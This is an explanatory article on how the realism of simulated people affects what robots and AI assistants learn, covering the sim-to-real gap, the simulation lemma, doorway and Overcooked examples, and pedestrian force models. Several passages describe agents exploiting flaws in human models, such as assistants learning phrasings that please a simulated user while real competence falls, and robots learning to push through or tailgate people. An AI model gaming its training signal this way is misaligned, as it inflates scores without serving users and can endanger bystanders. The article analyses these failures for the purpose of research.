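# How the realism of simulated people affects the social behaviour that robots and AI assistants learn

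## Why agents are trained with simulated people

A simulated person is a computer program that stands in for a human while engineers train or test a machine that will interact with people. The machine, or agent, may be a delivery robot that has to cross a busy lobby, a robotic arm that washes or feeds a patient, or an assistant that answers questions in conversation. Engineers write or train the simulated person, also called a human model, because the agent needs far more practice encounters than real people could provide. The agent learns how to behave around people largely from these simulated encounters, so its habits depend on how the human model behaved.

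### A robot crossing a lobby

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually shifts towards actions that score higher. For example, a robot might have to get from the lift to the front door of a hotel while guests walk about. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, trained a robot to walk among pedestrians in city streets, and their settings can be used for the hotel example too.

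Ten times a second, the robot receives an observation containing a map of the passable ground around it, the position and velocity of up to 20 people within ten metres, the goal's location, and the robot's own previous command. It then chooses an action, which consists of a forward speed and a turning rate. The simulator moves the robot and the people, then returns a reward. The robot gains 5 points for arriving within 0.3 metres of the goal. It loses 5 points if it touches a person or runs onto impassable ground, and the attempt ends. At all other steps, it gains half a point per metre of progress and loses 0.01 points for the time taken, with small deductions for reversing and for jerky turns. Each attempt is called an episode and lasts until the robot arrives, collides or reaches the 18-second limit.

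The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. In this case it is a neural network with 1.6 million adjustable numbers, which start out more or less at random. After each batch of episodes the training algorithm changes those numbers so that actions with better consequences become more likely. Formally, it looks for the policy π with the highest expected return,

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ],

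where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ (0.99 here) makes a later reward count for slightly less than an earlier one.

Ignoring γ and the small deductions, a clean 15-metre crossing in 12 seconds scores about 11 points: a little over 7 for progress and 5 for arriving, less 1.2 for time. Getting halfway and then walking into a guest scores about −1.9, almost the same as standing by the lift for the full 18 seconds (−1.8). None of these terms rewards courtesy. Other researchers do penalise coming too close, but only at very short range. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) deducted points for closeness only when the gap to the nearest person fell below 0.2 metres, and *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) kept the same threshold. The robot has to learn everything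 else about people, such as how early to slow down or whether to expect others to make room, from the way the simulated people move.

Mathematically, the simulated people are part of the environment, like the floor and the walls. A simulator's transition function computes the next state from the current state and the agent's action. The human model is the part of that function that determines what the people do.

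### Why real people cannot supply the practice

Wang and colleagues trained their robot for 100 million steps. Each step represents a tenth of a second, so the training amounts to 116 days of continuous walking among pedestrians. With at most 180 steps per episode, it took at least 550,000 episodes. In simulation, this took 26 hours on one graphics card. Other projects use less training, though still a great deal. Chen and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes of reinforcement learning after 3,000 demonstrations, and *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) reports 20 million steps across 16 parallel simulations.

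Training with live volunteers is even harder to imagine for robots that touch people. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) presented a simulator in which robots scratch a person's itch, bathe, feed or dress them, give them water, or lift their arm back onto a bed. Each policy took 50,000 trials of 20 seconds, or about 278 hours of assistance. The team trained policies for four robots on all six tasks and ran each training process from three random starting points. With live volunteers, the experiment would have needed about 20,000 hours.

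Training with real people takes time, and it can also hurt them. An untrained policy acts almost at random and learns to avoid collisions by having them. A robot that washes people with a washcloth would likewise learn how hard to press by sometimes pressing too hard on someone's arm. A volunteer can reasonably agree to try a robot that already works, but it is harder to justify asking anyone to agree to be hurt while it learns, especially someone who needs the care because they cannot move away.

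Conversation carries less physical risk than contact with a robot, and some developers train assistants on live users. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of simulated environments for language-model agents, describes one such system, OpenClaw-RL. Most developers still simulate users because, according to the survey, real users are too few and too unpredictable for reinforcement learning. Conversation can also harm live users, for example through a bad answer to a medical question.

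Robots have occasionally practised with people at length, but this took a lot of time. In *i-Sim2Real* (2022), Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues taught a robot arm at Google to keep up table-tennis rallies with amateur players by alternating between simulation and live play. Training and evaluating the policies took roughly 20 hours for each of the five players, four of whom had co-written the paper, and the team had no time to repeat the training from different random starts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024), a survey of real-world results, presents human models as the way to avoid such long sessions with people. Researchers either learn these models from data or, where the behaviour is simple, write them by hand.

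### Pedestrians, patients and users

Different agents need different kinds of simulated people. A robot in a lobby or street needs simulated pedestrians, which researchers usually represent as discs on a floor plan. The human model only determines where each disc moves next. It can use a formula for attraction and repulsion, a trained predictor, or a recording of real walkers.

A robot learning to give physical care needs a simulated human body to practise on. The one in Assistive Gym has 40 controllable joints and average adult proportions, and each new simulated person is randomly given one of three impairments: a tremor, weak joints (down to a quarter of normal strength) or a restricted range of motion (down to half). Erickson and colleagues also gave the person preferences by reducing the robot's reward when it spills food, moves fast or applies force in the wrong place. In some experiments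 the person tries to hold still, and in others a second policy, trained together with the robot's, moves the person's arm or head to help.

For a conversational assistant, the simulated person is a user, or a patient describing symptoms, and exists only as text. The observation is the conversation so far, the action is the assistant's next message, and the human model, now usually a large language model, writes the reply. The assistant can't directly observe most of what matters about this person. Li and colleagues describe user modelling as tracking preferences, intentions and progress on a task during a dialogue, and none of these can be read directly from the transcript.

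### The sim-to-real gap

Every simulator simplifies, and the sim-to-real gap is the difference that results between simulation and the world. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two things that the phrase tends to run together. The reality gap is a difference between two environments, the simulated one and the real one. The performance gap is a difference between two scores of the same policy,

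G(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |.

A crude simulator can still produce a policy that works. Aljalbout and colleagues think a simulator can't copy reality exactly and doesn't need to, as long as the policy is robust to the simulator's errors.

Most of the listed causes of the gap between simulation and reality are physical. Real objects bend and slip in ways that simulators leave out, real sensors produce messier noise, and real motors respond late. The list also includes human behaviour, with the warning that a policy could exploit wrong assumptions about people, though human behaviour doesn't fit there quite as well as friction does.

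An engineer can measure the friction of a lobby floor before training a robot, because it is the same whichever policy drives the robot. But guests' behaviour depends on what the robot does, so nobody can observe it until a reasonably competent robot exists, and the simulation is supposed to produce that robot. Abeyruwan and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. In their table-tennis study, they first modelled each player from balls hit across the table while the robot did nothing. Each model consisted of 16 numbers that set the limits of the ball's starting position, velocity and landing point. These numbers shifted substantially once the players had rallied with the robot, because people play differently with a partner, and shifted much less after a further round.

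Most of the improvement also seems to have come from the better human model. When the team trained a new policy with the later human model from the start, beginners and intermediate players had rallies as good as with the full alternating procedure, with 35 per cent as much live practice. The one advanced player did not fit this pattern, and with five players it is hard to say why.

Errors in simulated people are also harder to find than errors in simulated physics, because people behave less consistently than machines. To diagnose a physics error, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends sending identical commands to the simulator and the real machine and comparing the responses. But a guest who meets the same robot in the same lobby twice might step left the first time and right the second, having learned something in between. Abeyruwan and colleagues report large variation between players and sometimes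 within one player, and they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the humans. Their policies also did worse with unfamiliar players, keeping about 70 per cent of their performance, while policies from a simpler procedure that went through simulation only once kept about 30 per cent.

*Physical AI* adds two sources of error that are easier to overlook than wrong dynamics, and both also apply to simulated people. The first is that training may not cover the situations the robot will meet. For example, a simulated crowd may contain no children or wheelchair users. The second is that success in simulation may not be success in reality, as when a crossing is scored as perfect even though it made a guest jump. Errors of any kind grow in a closed loop, where each response affects the next. A small mistake by the robot changes a pedestrian's step, which puts the robot in a situation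 slightly further from anything in its training.

### Four senses of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a human model matches real people in the respects that matter for a stated use. Writers on the subject call a human model realistic for at least four different reasons:

1. It looks right. The walk, the face or the turn of phrase would pass for a person's.
2. It matches recorded behaviour. Given a situation from a log, it does what the person in the log did.
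3. It reacts rightly to the agent. When the agent does something new, it responds as a person would.
4. It leads to the right policy. An agent trained with it goes on to behave well with real people.

Some of these senses have standard measurements. Aljalbout and colleagues list image-similarity scores for looks. For recorded behaviour, they give the replay error, which is the average squared distance between real and simulated states when the simulator repeats a logged series of actions. A correlation coefficient comes closest to measuring the fourth sense. Researchers run several policies both in simulation and in reality, and check whether those that do better in one also do better in the other. None of these directly measures reaction. A recording shows what a woman did when the robot turned left, but not what she would have done if it had turned right.

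Wang and colleagues found a clear case in which the four do not rise and fall together. Their simulated pedestrians repeat the tracks of real people from walking-tour videos. The tracks are about as accurate as the video tracking allows, but the pedestrians don't react to the robot and would walk straight through it. The team also trained two policies in the same scenes with pedestrians that do react. In one, the pedestrians were controlled by a social-force model (a formula that pushes people apart), and in the other by Trajectron++, a predictor trained on the same videos. In Arena, a separate simulator whose pedestrians react to the robot, the policy trained on recordings succeeded in 81 per cent of 160 scenarios, against 70 per cent for the Trajectron++ version and 58 per cent for the social-force version. On a real four-legged robot, the policy trained on recordings succeeded in 19 of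 20 trials and the Trajectron++ version in 15.

The suggested explanation is that a learned model smooths away rare behaviour and accumulates error as it runs, while a recording keeps the variety of behaviour seen on the street. This is plausible, but the real trials were few and consisted of scripted encounters, which may suit a robot that has learned to expect no cooperation. Reactions may still matter, but the result means that a human model can be wrong in an obvious respect and still produce the better robot.

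Li and colleagues describe a similar case in text, where a predicted web page closely matches the real one in wording and meaning but omits the one product the agent was asked to buy. A less exact prediction that includes the product leads the agent to the correct next step.

### Training with a human model and testing with one

Which sense of fidelity matters most depends on what the human model is used for. In training, the model has to produce a good policy, and researchers sometimes make it unrealistic on purpose. Van Der Meer and colleagues used the same pedestrian model in training and in tests, but during training the pedestrians could not see the robot, so that it would take full responsibility for avoiding them. During tests they could see it, because that is more realistic. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) describes the same switch under the name "ghost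 mode". According to *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance*, invisibility keeps a robot from learning to get through by making people yield.

In testing, the human model has to predict how the agent would fare with real people, so distorting the model for convenience gives a wrong answer. The same controller can look competent or dangerous depending on a setting in the human model. Chen and colleagues tested with the robot visible to the simulated pedestrians and with it invisible, and treated the visible robot as the more realistic one. When the robot was invisible, one steered by ORCA, a rule under which each party does part of the avoiding, failed badly because the pedestrians were no longer doing their part.

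Using the same human model for training and testing also makes it harder to tell how an agent will perform with real people. The policies of Van Der Meer and colleagues succeeded in 94 to 95 per cent of their main simulated tests, where the pedestrians followed the same equations as those in training. This is good evidence of how the robots perform among such pedestrians, but weaker evidence of how they would perform among real people in a lobby. Li and colleagues raise the same objection to training assistants with simulated users and then scoring them with other language models, because an improvement may reflect agreement with the evaluator more than any benefit to a real user.

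## How an error in the human model becomes a habit of the agent

Reinforcement learning keeps whichever policy scores highest, and a policy's score depends on the people around it. Let h stand for the way real people behave, ĥ for the human model, and J(π, h) for the expected return of policy π among people who behave like h. An engineer wants a policy that makes J(π, h) large. Training in simulation looks for

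π̂ = argmax_π J(π, ĥ),

which is the best response to the human model. If every simulated pedestrian steps aside, a policy that counts on this reaches the door sooner than one that slows down in case somebody doesn't, so training favours the policy that counts on it. The robot then behaves the same way in a real lobby, and nothing in its training has prepared it for a guest who stands still.

A simulator can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still get one crucial step wrong, and a policy can learn to bring that step about repeatedly. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) calls this simulator exploitation. Average accuracy on recorded data can hide the problem because the data come from situations that someone else's behaviour produced, and the trained policy's behaviour leads to different ones.

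### A robot at a doorway

Suppose a robot and a person reach a narrow doorway together. If the robot pushes through and the person yields, the robot earns 1 point. If the person doesn't yield, they collide and the robot loses 10. Waiting earns 0.5 whatever the person does. When people yield with probability p, pushing earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 11p − 10.

This beats waiting only if p is above 10.5/11, or about 95.5 per cent. Now suppose that real people yield 90 per cent of the time, so that pushing really earns −0.1 and the robot ought to wait. What it learns depends on the human model:

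| How often simulated people yield | Policy the robot learns | Score in simulation | Score with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | wait | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% | wait | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 96% | push | 0.56 | −0.10 |
| 99% | push | 0.89 | −0.10 |

The 80 per cent model is wrong by ten percentage points and does no harm, while the 99 per cent model is wrong by nine and loses the robot 0.6 points at every encounter. A robot trained with one of the 95 and 96 per cent models learns to wait and a robot trained with the other learns to push, even though the two models are almost identical.

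The harmful model also gives the higher training score, so an engineer who compared two robots, each in its own simulator, would choose the one that pushes. If real people always yielded, a robot that waited would lose half a point per encounter, whereas if they never yielded, a robot that pushed would lose 10.5. With these scores, it is much safer to underestimate how often people yield than to overestimate it, though a smaller penalty for collisions or a larger one for delays would move the threshold.

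Something very similar happened to a driving planner. *CarPlanner* (2025) describes training the same planner in two ways on recordings of city traffic, once with simulated road users that reacted to the car and once with road users that followed predicted paths whatever the car did. In one test scene, the planner trained with reactive road users drove forward while pedestrians were crossing, as if they would let it through, and hit them. Over the whole test it scored 91.0 out of 100, against 94.1 for the version trained on fixed paths. However, the test favoured that version, because the pedestrians in the test repeated recorded movements and could not have yielded. *CarPlanner* still treats reactive road users as the more realistic assumption.

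### How far a small error can spread

The doorway involves a single decision, but a robot makes hundreds in an episode, and an early error changes all the later situations. A result called the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far the scores in two worlds can drift apart. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it in its modern form. The real world and the simulator share the same states and actions, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. From any state and under any policy, the probabilities of the next state differ between the two worlds by at most ε_T, adding up the absolute differences, and the expected rewards differ by at most ε_R. Then, for every policy π and starting state s,

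| V^π(s) − V̂^π(s) | ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²),

where V^π(s) is the expected discounted return in the real world and V̂^π(s) the same quantity in the simulator.

The human model is part of the transition function, so ε_T includes its errors. If simulated people yield 99 per cent of the time and real people 90 per cent, the model overestimates the probability of yielding by 0.09 and underestimates the probability of refusing by 0.09, so ε_T is 0.18.

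The last term contains a square because 1/(1 − γ) enters twice. At a single step, the simulator misplaces at most ε_T/2 of the probability, and a wrong next state can change the rest of the return by at most 1/(1 − γ). The same error can recur at every later step, and the discounted sum over those steps adds a second factor of 1/(1 − γ). *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to the return. The effect of reward errors therefore grows in proportion to the horizon, while the effect of transition errors grows with its square.

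Over long episodes the bound becomes useless. With γ at 0.99, no return can exceed 100. For the model that is wrong by nine percentage points at each step, the lemma allows a gap of 891, which says nothing about two numbers that both lie between 0 and 100. Lobel and Parr trace the problem to the step-by-step proof, which lets the simulator misplace a fresh share of probability every time, until it has misplaced more than there is. They keep track of what the two worlds still have in common. If the distributions overlap by at least 1 − ε_T/2 after one step, they overlap by at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ after t steps, and this share can shrink towards zero but never go below it. The resulting bound is

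| V^π(s) − V̂^π(s) | ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

For the same model, the new bound is about 90. For a model that is wrong by one percentage point, the old bound is 99 and the new one is about 50. So even under the better bound, a very small error could lose the agent half of the maximum reward.

No one can tighten the bound further without extra assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it exactly. In their case, the agent earns a point at every step forever in one world, but in the other it has a small chance at each step of entering a state where it earns nothing and which it can never leave. When a robot misjudges which way a pedestrian will step, it can usually stop and start again, so the real gap will be far smaller than the bound. A collision that ends the episode is closer to the worst case.

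The lemma compares the value of one policy in two worlds. To bound the loss from training in the wrong world, Lobel and Parr add two such gaps in value, one for the truly best policy and one for the policy that training found. At the doorway, the 99 per cent model's value for waiting is correct and its value for pushing is 0.99 too high, so the loss can be at most 0.99, and the actual loss is 0.6. The 80 per cent model's error for pushing is larger, at 1.1, but it causes no loss because the robot never learns to push.

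Dann and colleagues would therefore judge a simulator by how accurately it estimates the value of policies, instead of by its predictions. They look for the policy whose simulated value is furthest from its real value and train the simulator to shrink that gap. This limits the harm any policy can do by exploiting the simulator. However, this measure doesn't always rank human models by the harm they cause, since at the doorway it would rank the 99 per cent model above the 80 per cent one.

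A second version of the lemma in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* is closer to how researchers build human models from data. In that version, the error comes from how badly the model fits its data and how far the new policy departs from the policy that produced the data. Recordings of people walking among other people can make the first source of error small, but they do little to reduce the second if no one in them behaves like the robot.

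### Four kinds of error

A human model can be too cooperative, too uniform, too skilled or unresponsive to the agent. One model can have several of these faults, but the agent learns a different habit from each.

An agent that trains with simulated people who are too cooperative never has to deal with refusal or confusion. The reactive pedestrians in *CarPlanner* seem to have been too cooperative, and so are simulated customers played by language models. According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), these customers give all the relevant information at the start and go along with the agent's mistakes. Agents succeeded with them up to 77.8 per cent of the time, against 63.6 per cent with real people. An agent trained with such customers would have little reason to learn to ask questions.

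When the simulated people are too uniform, the agent can learn to fit their particular behaviour instead of learning the general skill. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained driving policies by self-play, in which one policy controls every car in the scene and so learns among copies of itself. The trained cars caused almost no collisions among these copies, but about ten times as many among cars that followed a simple rule for keeping their distance from the car ahead. Training by self-play for 100 billion steps did not steadily reduce this difference.

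*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a similar effect in conversation. One agent trained with a language-model user set to give nearly the same reply each time, and another trained with a more variable version of that user. As in the doorway example, the training score was misleading. The agent with the predictable user earned higher scores, and earned them sooner, while its real competence at the tasks declined. *LOGIGEN* attributes this to phrasings that reliably drew favourable replies from that one model.

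A simulated person who is too skilled does part of the task that a real person could not. *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) warns that an assistive robot that assumes an optimal human can perform dramatically worse with a real one. This risk is inherent in co-optimization, where a simulated patient and a robot train together on a shared reward, because the patient becomes an expert at being helped by that robot. The study used co-optimization for a robot that scratches an itch, and made some of the simulated patients less active by penalizing their effort.

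Some simulated people do the same thing whatever the agent does. The driving benchmark in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) lets simulated cars react but makes pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements, because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". Once a vehicle leaves its own recorded path, the recorded movements of the others no longer fit the situation. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), a test of simulated traffic, found that this led to many collisions with replayed traffic and far fewer with learned models. An agent that trains among replayed people gains nothing by edging forward or signalling, because no one responds, so it learns to give way to everyone.

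That habit can be useful, as it was for Wang and colleagues' street robot, which did better after training with recorded walkers than with reactive ones. Some developers choose replay on purpose. *DriveMLP* (2026) rewards a car for staying close to the path a human driver took in the recording, and the comparison would be meaningless if the other traffic behaved differently.

The evidence on which kind of traffic trains the better driver is mixed. In *SimScale* (2025), training scenes with reactive traffic raised the driving score from 43.7 to 44.4 with one image-processing network and from 45.6 to 46.7 with another, although there were fewer of these scenes. The planner in *CarPlanner*, trained only with unresponsive traffic, beat a rule-based rival by four points when the test traffic was also unresponsive, but fell half a point behind it when the traffic reacted. Most of these differences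 are small, and the ranking of the methods depends partly on the traffic used in the test.

### Why optimism is safer against an opponent

By 2019, agents trained by self-play had performed impressively against human experts at Go, StarCraft and Dota without playing against humans in training. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) asked why training without humans had hurt the agents' performance so little, and whether it would hurt more when an agent had to work with a person instead of beating one.

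Their explanation starts with two small games. In the competitive one, the agent expects its human opponent to play perfectly, so it picks the branch that guarantees 3 points. The human makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, both players share the score. The agent picks the branch worth 8, expecting the human to make the matching move, but the human makes the other move and they get 1, the lowest possible score.

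The same holds in general. Let v be the score when both sides play perfectly. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent that prepares for the strongest opponent gets at least v against anybody, because an opponent's departure from perfect play cannot lower the agent's score. In a game with a shared score, v is the most the pair can achieve, so a partner's departure from perfect play cannot raise the score and may lower it, with no guaranteed minimum. Self-play in a large game only approximates perfect play, so the guarantee is approximate too, but overestimating the human still tends to be safe in competition and dangerous in cooperation. Passing someone in a doorway, washing a patient and answering a user's question are all closer to cooperation.

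### The Overcooked study

To test this, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, and each soup earns the pair 20 points. The team designed five kitchens that make coordination hard in different ways. In Cramped Room the cooks get in each other's way, in Coordination Ring they have to agree which direction to walk, and in Forced Coordination neither can serve a soup alone.

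The team recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. It discarded games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone, then split the rest in two. The team used each half to train a small neural network to predict a player's next action from the current situation, a method called behaviour cloning. One clone served as a training partner, and the other, the proxy human, stood in for real people in the tests. Because the weakest games had been removed, both clones learned from somewhat better players than the full group.

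The researchers compared three main kinds of agent: one trained by self-play, one trained within a small population of agents that played with each other, and one trained with the cloned human. In most kitchens, an agent that trained with a competent clone from the start never learned to cook well, because the clone earned the points by itself. The researchers had to begin the third agent's training with self-play and bring in the clone gradually.

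In simulation, agents that had trained with themselves or with each other scored very well in those pairings. They scored far worse with the proxy human, and struggled to match even a clone. The agent that had trained with a cloned human did much better with the proxy, but still fell short of an agent that had trained with the proxy itself. The gap shows how much the imperfect human model lowered its score. A planning algorithm was even more sensitive to errors in the model of its partner. It did well with an exact copy of its partner's policy, but when it planned with one clone and played with the other, the pair could get stuck in a loop for the rest of the game.

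Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the cloned human scored higher than the other two agents in three kitchens, and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. The overall effect of agent type was significant (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), as were the separate comparisons with self-play (p = 0.01) and with the population (p < 0.01).

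These figures leave out 41 games in which the person made no real attempt to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The team reasonably removed them because the participants knew they were playing with an AI and may have been testing its limits. But people in hotel lobbies also test robots' limits, so the result with every game included may better indicate how an agent would perform in a public place.

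The advantage was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that people adapted to the agents, which the proxy human could not do. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents often kept trying to go one way round and collided with the human until the human gave way. In Cramped Room, they carried soup along one fixed route even when someone was standing in it, and people learned to keep clear. The pair's score recovers in such cases because the person works around the agent's habit, so an inconsiderate agent can look adequate if judged by score alone. The difference may also be partly due to the team improving the agents' training settings after the user study and rerunning only the simulations.

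People could not work around some of the habits. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one. They would wait for the human to deliver a soup from it while the human was filling the other pot.

A cloned human acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so it leads the agent into a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues considered whether this variety had helped the agent more than the clone's likeness to people, but thought this unlikely. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, later found evidence that makes it more plausible. They trained ten self-play agents for each kitchen and paired them with one another. They then repeated the training with games that started from situations collected in such pairings, although each agent still practised only with itself.

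| Kitchen | Score with itself | Score with other agents | Score with other agents after varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Familiarity with more situations fixed most of the coordination failure in the last two kitchens and much of it in Coordination Ring, without any data about people. But the partners here were other agents, which may share habits that people lack. In Asymmetric Advantages, the kitchen with two pots, Gessler and colleagues' agents had no trouble working together, while Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents left people waiting at the wrong pot. Too little variety in the training situations therefore explains much of the failure between agents, and an unknown part of the failure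 with people. Later training methods for Overcooked aim for variety directly, by training agents with a range of partners.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites the 2019 study as a precedent for training assistants with simulated users learned from human conversations. *MIMESIS* (2026) compared agents trained with a learned user of this kind to agents trained with GPT-5.5 in the user's role. The first group performed better with all nine simulated users that neither group had encountered in training.

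*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still clones its test humans from the original recordings. Those clones are probably too uniform. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared clones with the people they imitate in three of the kitchens and found that the clones covered only some of the ways real players divided the cooking and serving.

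## How simulated pedestrians and crowds are built

Simulated pedestrians are usually discs moved by a rule. The rule takes a disc's position, velocity and destination, along with the positions and velocities of everyone nearby, and returns an acceleration. *A Comparative Study of Human Motion Models in Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2025) puts three such rules into this common form: the social force model, the headed social force model and ORCA. The engineer only has to supply a list of waypoints for each person, and the rule steers the person along them and away from other people.

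In the simulator, people adjust their movements every hundredth of a second, while the robot chooses a new action four times a second. The simulated people can therefore correct course 25 times for each decision the robot makes. They also know everyone's exact position and speed. Both advantages make them better at avoiding collisions than real guests in a hotel lobby.

### The social force model

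In 1995 Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, proposed that pedestrians move as if forces acted on them. These are not physical pushes. They stand for a person's motivation to speed up, slow down or turn, and since several motives can be at work at once, the model adds them together as physics adds forces. Five years later Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek, in *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic*, used a version of the model to study crowds escaping through exits. In that version a person of mass m and velocity v accelerates according to

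m dv/dt = m (v⁰ − v) / τ + Σⱼ A exp[(rⱼ − dⱼ) / B] nⱼ + forces from walls.

The first term is the driving force, which moves the person's current velocity towards the desired velocity v⁰ over a time τ. The desired velocity points towards the goal. The second term is the repulsion from each other person j. The distance between the two people's centres is dⱼ and the sum of their radii is rⱼ, so dⱼ − rⱼ is the gap between their bodies. The direction pointing away from person j is nⱼ. Further forces for squashing and friction apply only when bodies touch.

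Helbing and colleagues set a pedestrian's mass m to 80 kg, the relaxation time τ to 0.5 seconds, the repulsion strength A to 2,000 newtons and its range B to 0.08 metres, with a normal walking speed of about 1 metre per second. At a gap of 0.2 metres the repulsion is 2,000 × e^(−2.5), or about 164 newtons. At 0.4 metres it is 2,000 × e^(−5), or about 13.5 newtons, a twelfth as much. The driving force on a stationary person is 80 × 1 / 0.5 = 160 newtons. The simulator treats a robot as another person, so a simulated pedestrian who walks straight at a stopped robot comes to rest about 0.2 metres in front of it, where the two forces balance.

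The 1995 model has different parameters, and its repulsion fades much more slowly. The table compares the acceleration away from a person standing still under the two sets of published values, for bodies with a radius of 0.3 metres.

| Gap between bodies | Force, 2000 version | Acceleration, 2000 version | Acceleration, 1995 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 2,000 N | 25 m/s² | 0.95 m/s² |
| 0.2 m | 164 N | 2.1 m/s² | 0.49 m/s² |
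| 0.4 m | 13.5 N | 0.17 m/s² | 0.25 m/s² |
| 0.8 m | 0.09 N | 0.001 m/s² | 0.07 m/s² |

Simulated pedestrians in the 2000 version hardly react until the robot is within half a metre, and then react strongly. In the 1995 version they start to drift away earlier, but the repulsion is so gentle that a pedestrian heading for the exact centre of a stopped robot would overlap it. Helbing and Molnár acknowledged that stronger repulsion at very close range would be more realistic, but left it out because the pedestrians in their simulations kept far enough apart without it. Both versions are called the social force model, but a robot could learn quite different passing distances from them.

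Helbing and colleagues chose A and B to match the distances people keep at normal speeds and the rate at which crowds pass through doors. Helbing and Molnár chose values compatible with pedestrian data and showed that their simulated crowds form lanes, as real crowds do. This is good evidence about how crowds flow. Neither set of values comes from encounters between individuals and robots, so the evidence is much weaker for what one person does when a robot approaches.

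In the 2000 version, Helbing and colleagues also gave all pedestrians the same parameters except body width, which they varied partly because perfectly symmetrical crowds could otherwise lock in place with all forces balanced. The same problem arises when two people meet head-on, since the repulsion pushes each of them straight back and no force pushes them sideways. Van Der Meer and colleagues therefore add a sideways force that, like the repulsion, grows as people get closer.

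The 2000 model lacks some features of the 1995 model. In 1995, Helbing and Molnár gave half weight to anything outside a 200-degree field of view. They also described random variation in behaviour and a temporary attraction to friends or shop windows, but left both out of their own simulations. In the 2000 model, repulsion depends only on distance, so a robot that comes within 0.2 metres of a simulated person's back pushes them forward with 164 newtons whether or not they can see it. A robot trained in this simulation by reinforcement learning could learn to tailgate people, because doing so clears its way.

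The force also depends on where people are now, not where they are going. Shiomi, Zanlungo and colleagues (2011), in *A Framework with a Pedestrian Simulator for Deploying Robots*, considered this suitable for a dense crowd but not for a shopping mall, where people are further apart. They used a variant that calculates when two people will be closest if both keep their current velocities, and how far apart they will be then. This lets the simulated pedestrians start avoiding each other well before they are close.

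### Adding a direction to face

A disc in the social force model moves equally easily in every direction. If an engineer tells it to walk back and forth between two points, it goes along a straight line and returns along the same line, which amounts to walking backwards. Farina, Fontanelli and colleagues (2017), in *Walking Ahead*, introduced the headed social force model to correct this. It keeps the forces of the 2000 model but gives each person a heading θ, and uses the forces differently in the forward and sideways directions:

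u_forward = (f⁰ + fᵉ) · e_forward

u_sideways = k_o (fᵉ · e_sideways) − k_d v_sideways

u_turn = −k_θ (θ − θ⁰) − k_ω ω.

Here f⁰ is the driving force, fᵉ is the total repulsion from people and walls, and the two e's are unit vectors pointing ahead of the person and to the side. Both forces affect forward motion, but only repulsion can move the person sideways. The term with k_d damps that sideways movement, so people sidestep when somebody is in the way and otherwise walk ahead. The last line is a torque that turns the body towards θ⁰, the direction of the driving force, and its term with the turning rate ω keeps the body from turning too far.

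The damping makes simulated people sidestep much more slowly. With Farina and colleagues' values (k_o = 1 and k_d = 500 kg/s), a constant sideways push of 164 newtons moves a person sideways at about 0.33 metres per second. In the plain social force model, the same push moves the person at about 1 metre per second. A robot that trains with the plain model therefore meets people who can get out of its way about three times as fast.

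Farina and colleagues compared the two models in 100 simulations of 20 people passing through a door. People left at almost the same rate, 2.70 per second with headings and 2.75 without, but their paths were much smoother with headings. The average squared jerk (jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes) was about 13 times lower, while people in the plain model vibrated and bounced off one another near the door. Earlier experiments had found that human walkers tend to keep jerk low, so this is some evidence of realism, mainly that the paths look right. They left the comparison with real walkers to later work.

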